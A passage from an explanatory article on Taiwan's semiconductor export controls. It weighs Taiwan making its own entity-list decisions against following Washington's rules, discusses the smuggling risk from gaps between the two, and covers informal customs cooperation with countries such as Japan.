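Taiwan also has practical reasons to judge cases itself. A Taiwanese official may know more than an American one about a trading company run by a Taiwanese family in Kunshan. Taiwanese prosecutors would also find it easier to explain to a court why a shipment endangered Taiwan than why it broke a policy made in Washington. For similar reasons, the think-tank researcher who criticised the entity list in August wanted officials to review older American listings one by one.

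The reply is that smugglers look for differences between countries' rules. If a chip needs a permit in America but not in Taiwan, a buyer has a reason to order it in Taiwan. Such a difference can last for years when Taiwan makes its own decisions. Taiwanese officials added SMIC to their entity list more than four years after the United States did. Wang Guo-chen, a researcher at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, told the November hearing that Taiwan needs rules that respond faster because the chip supply chain is changing more and more quickly.

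This reply is a good argument against a rule looser than Washington's, but not against a stricter one. A smuggler gains nothing if Taiwan refuses a sale that the United States would have allowed. Taiwan could therefore treat the American thresholds as a minimum, adding whatever Washington adds but making a separate decision before removing anything. It would still have to explain to Nvidia and American officials why it refused a sale that Washington had approved.

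Separate judgement would also be of little use without information from abroad. Hsueh Ching-wen, who teaches trade law at National Chengchi University, told 公視新聞 that Taiwan should pursue technical cooperation with other governments and didn't need a formal international agreement to do so. That suits Taiwan, because most countries don't formally recognise its government. Japanese customs officers, for example, can tell their Taiwanese counterparts where a shipment went even if the two governments haven't signed a treaty.
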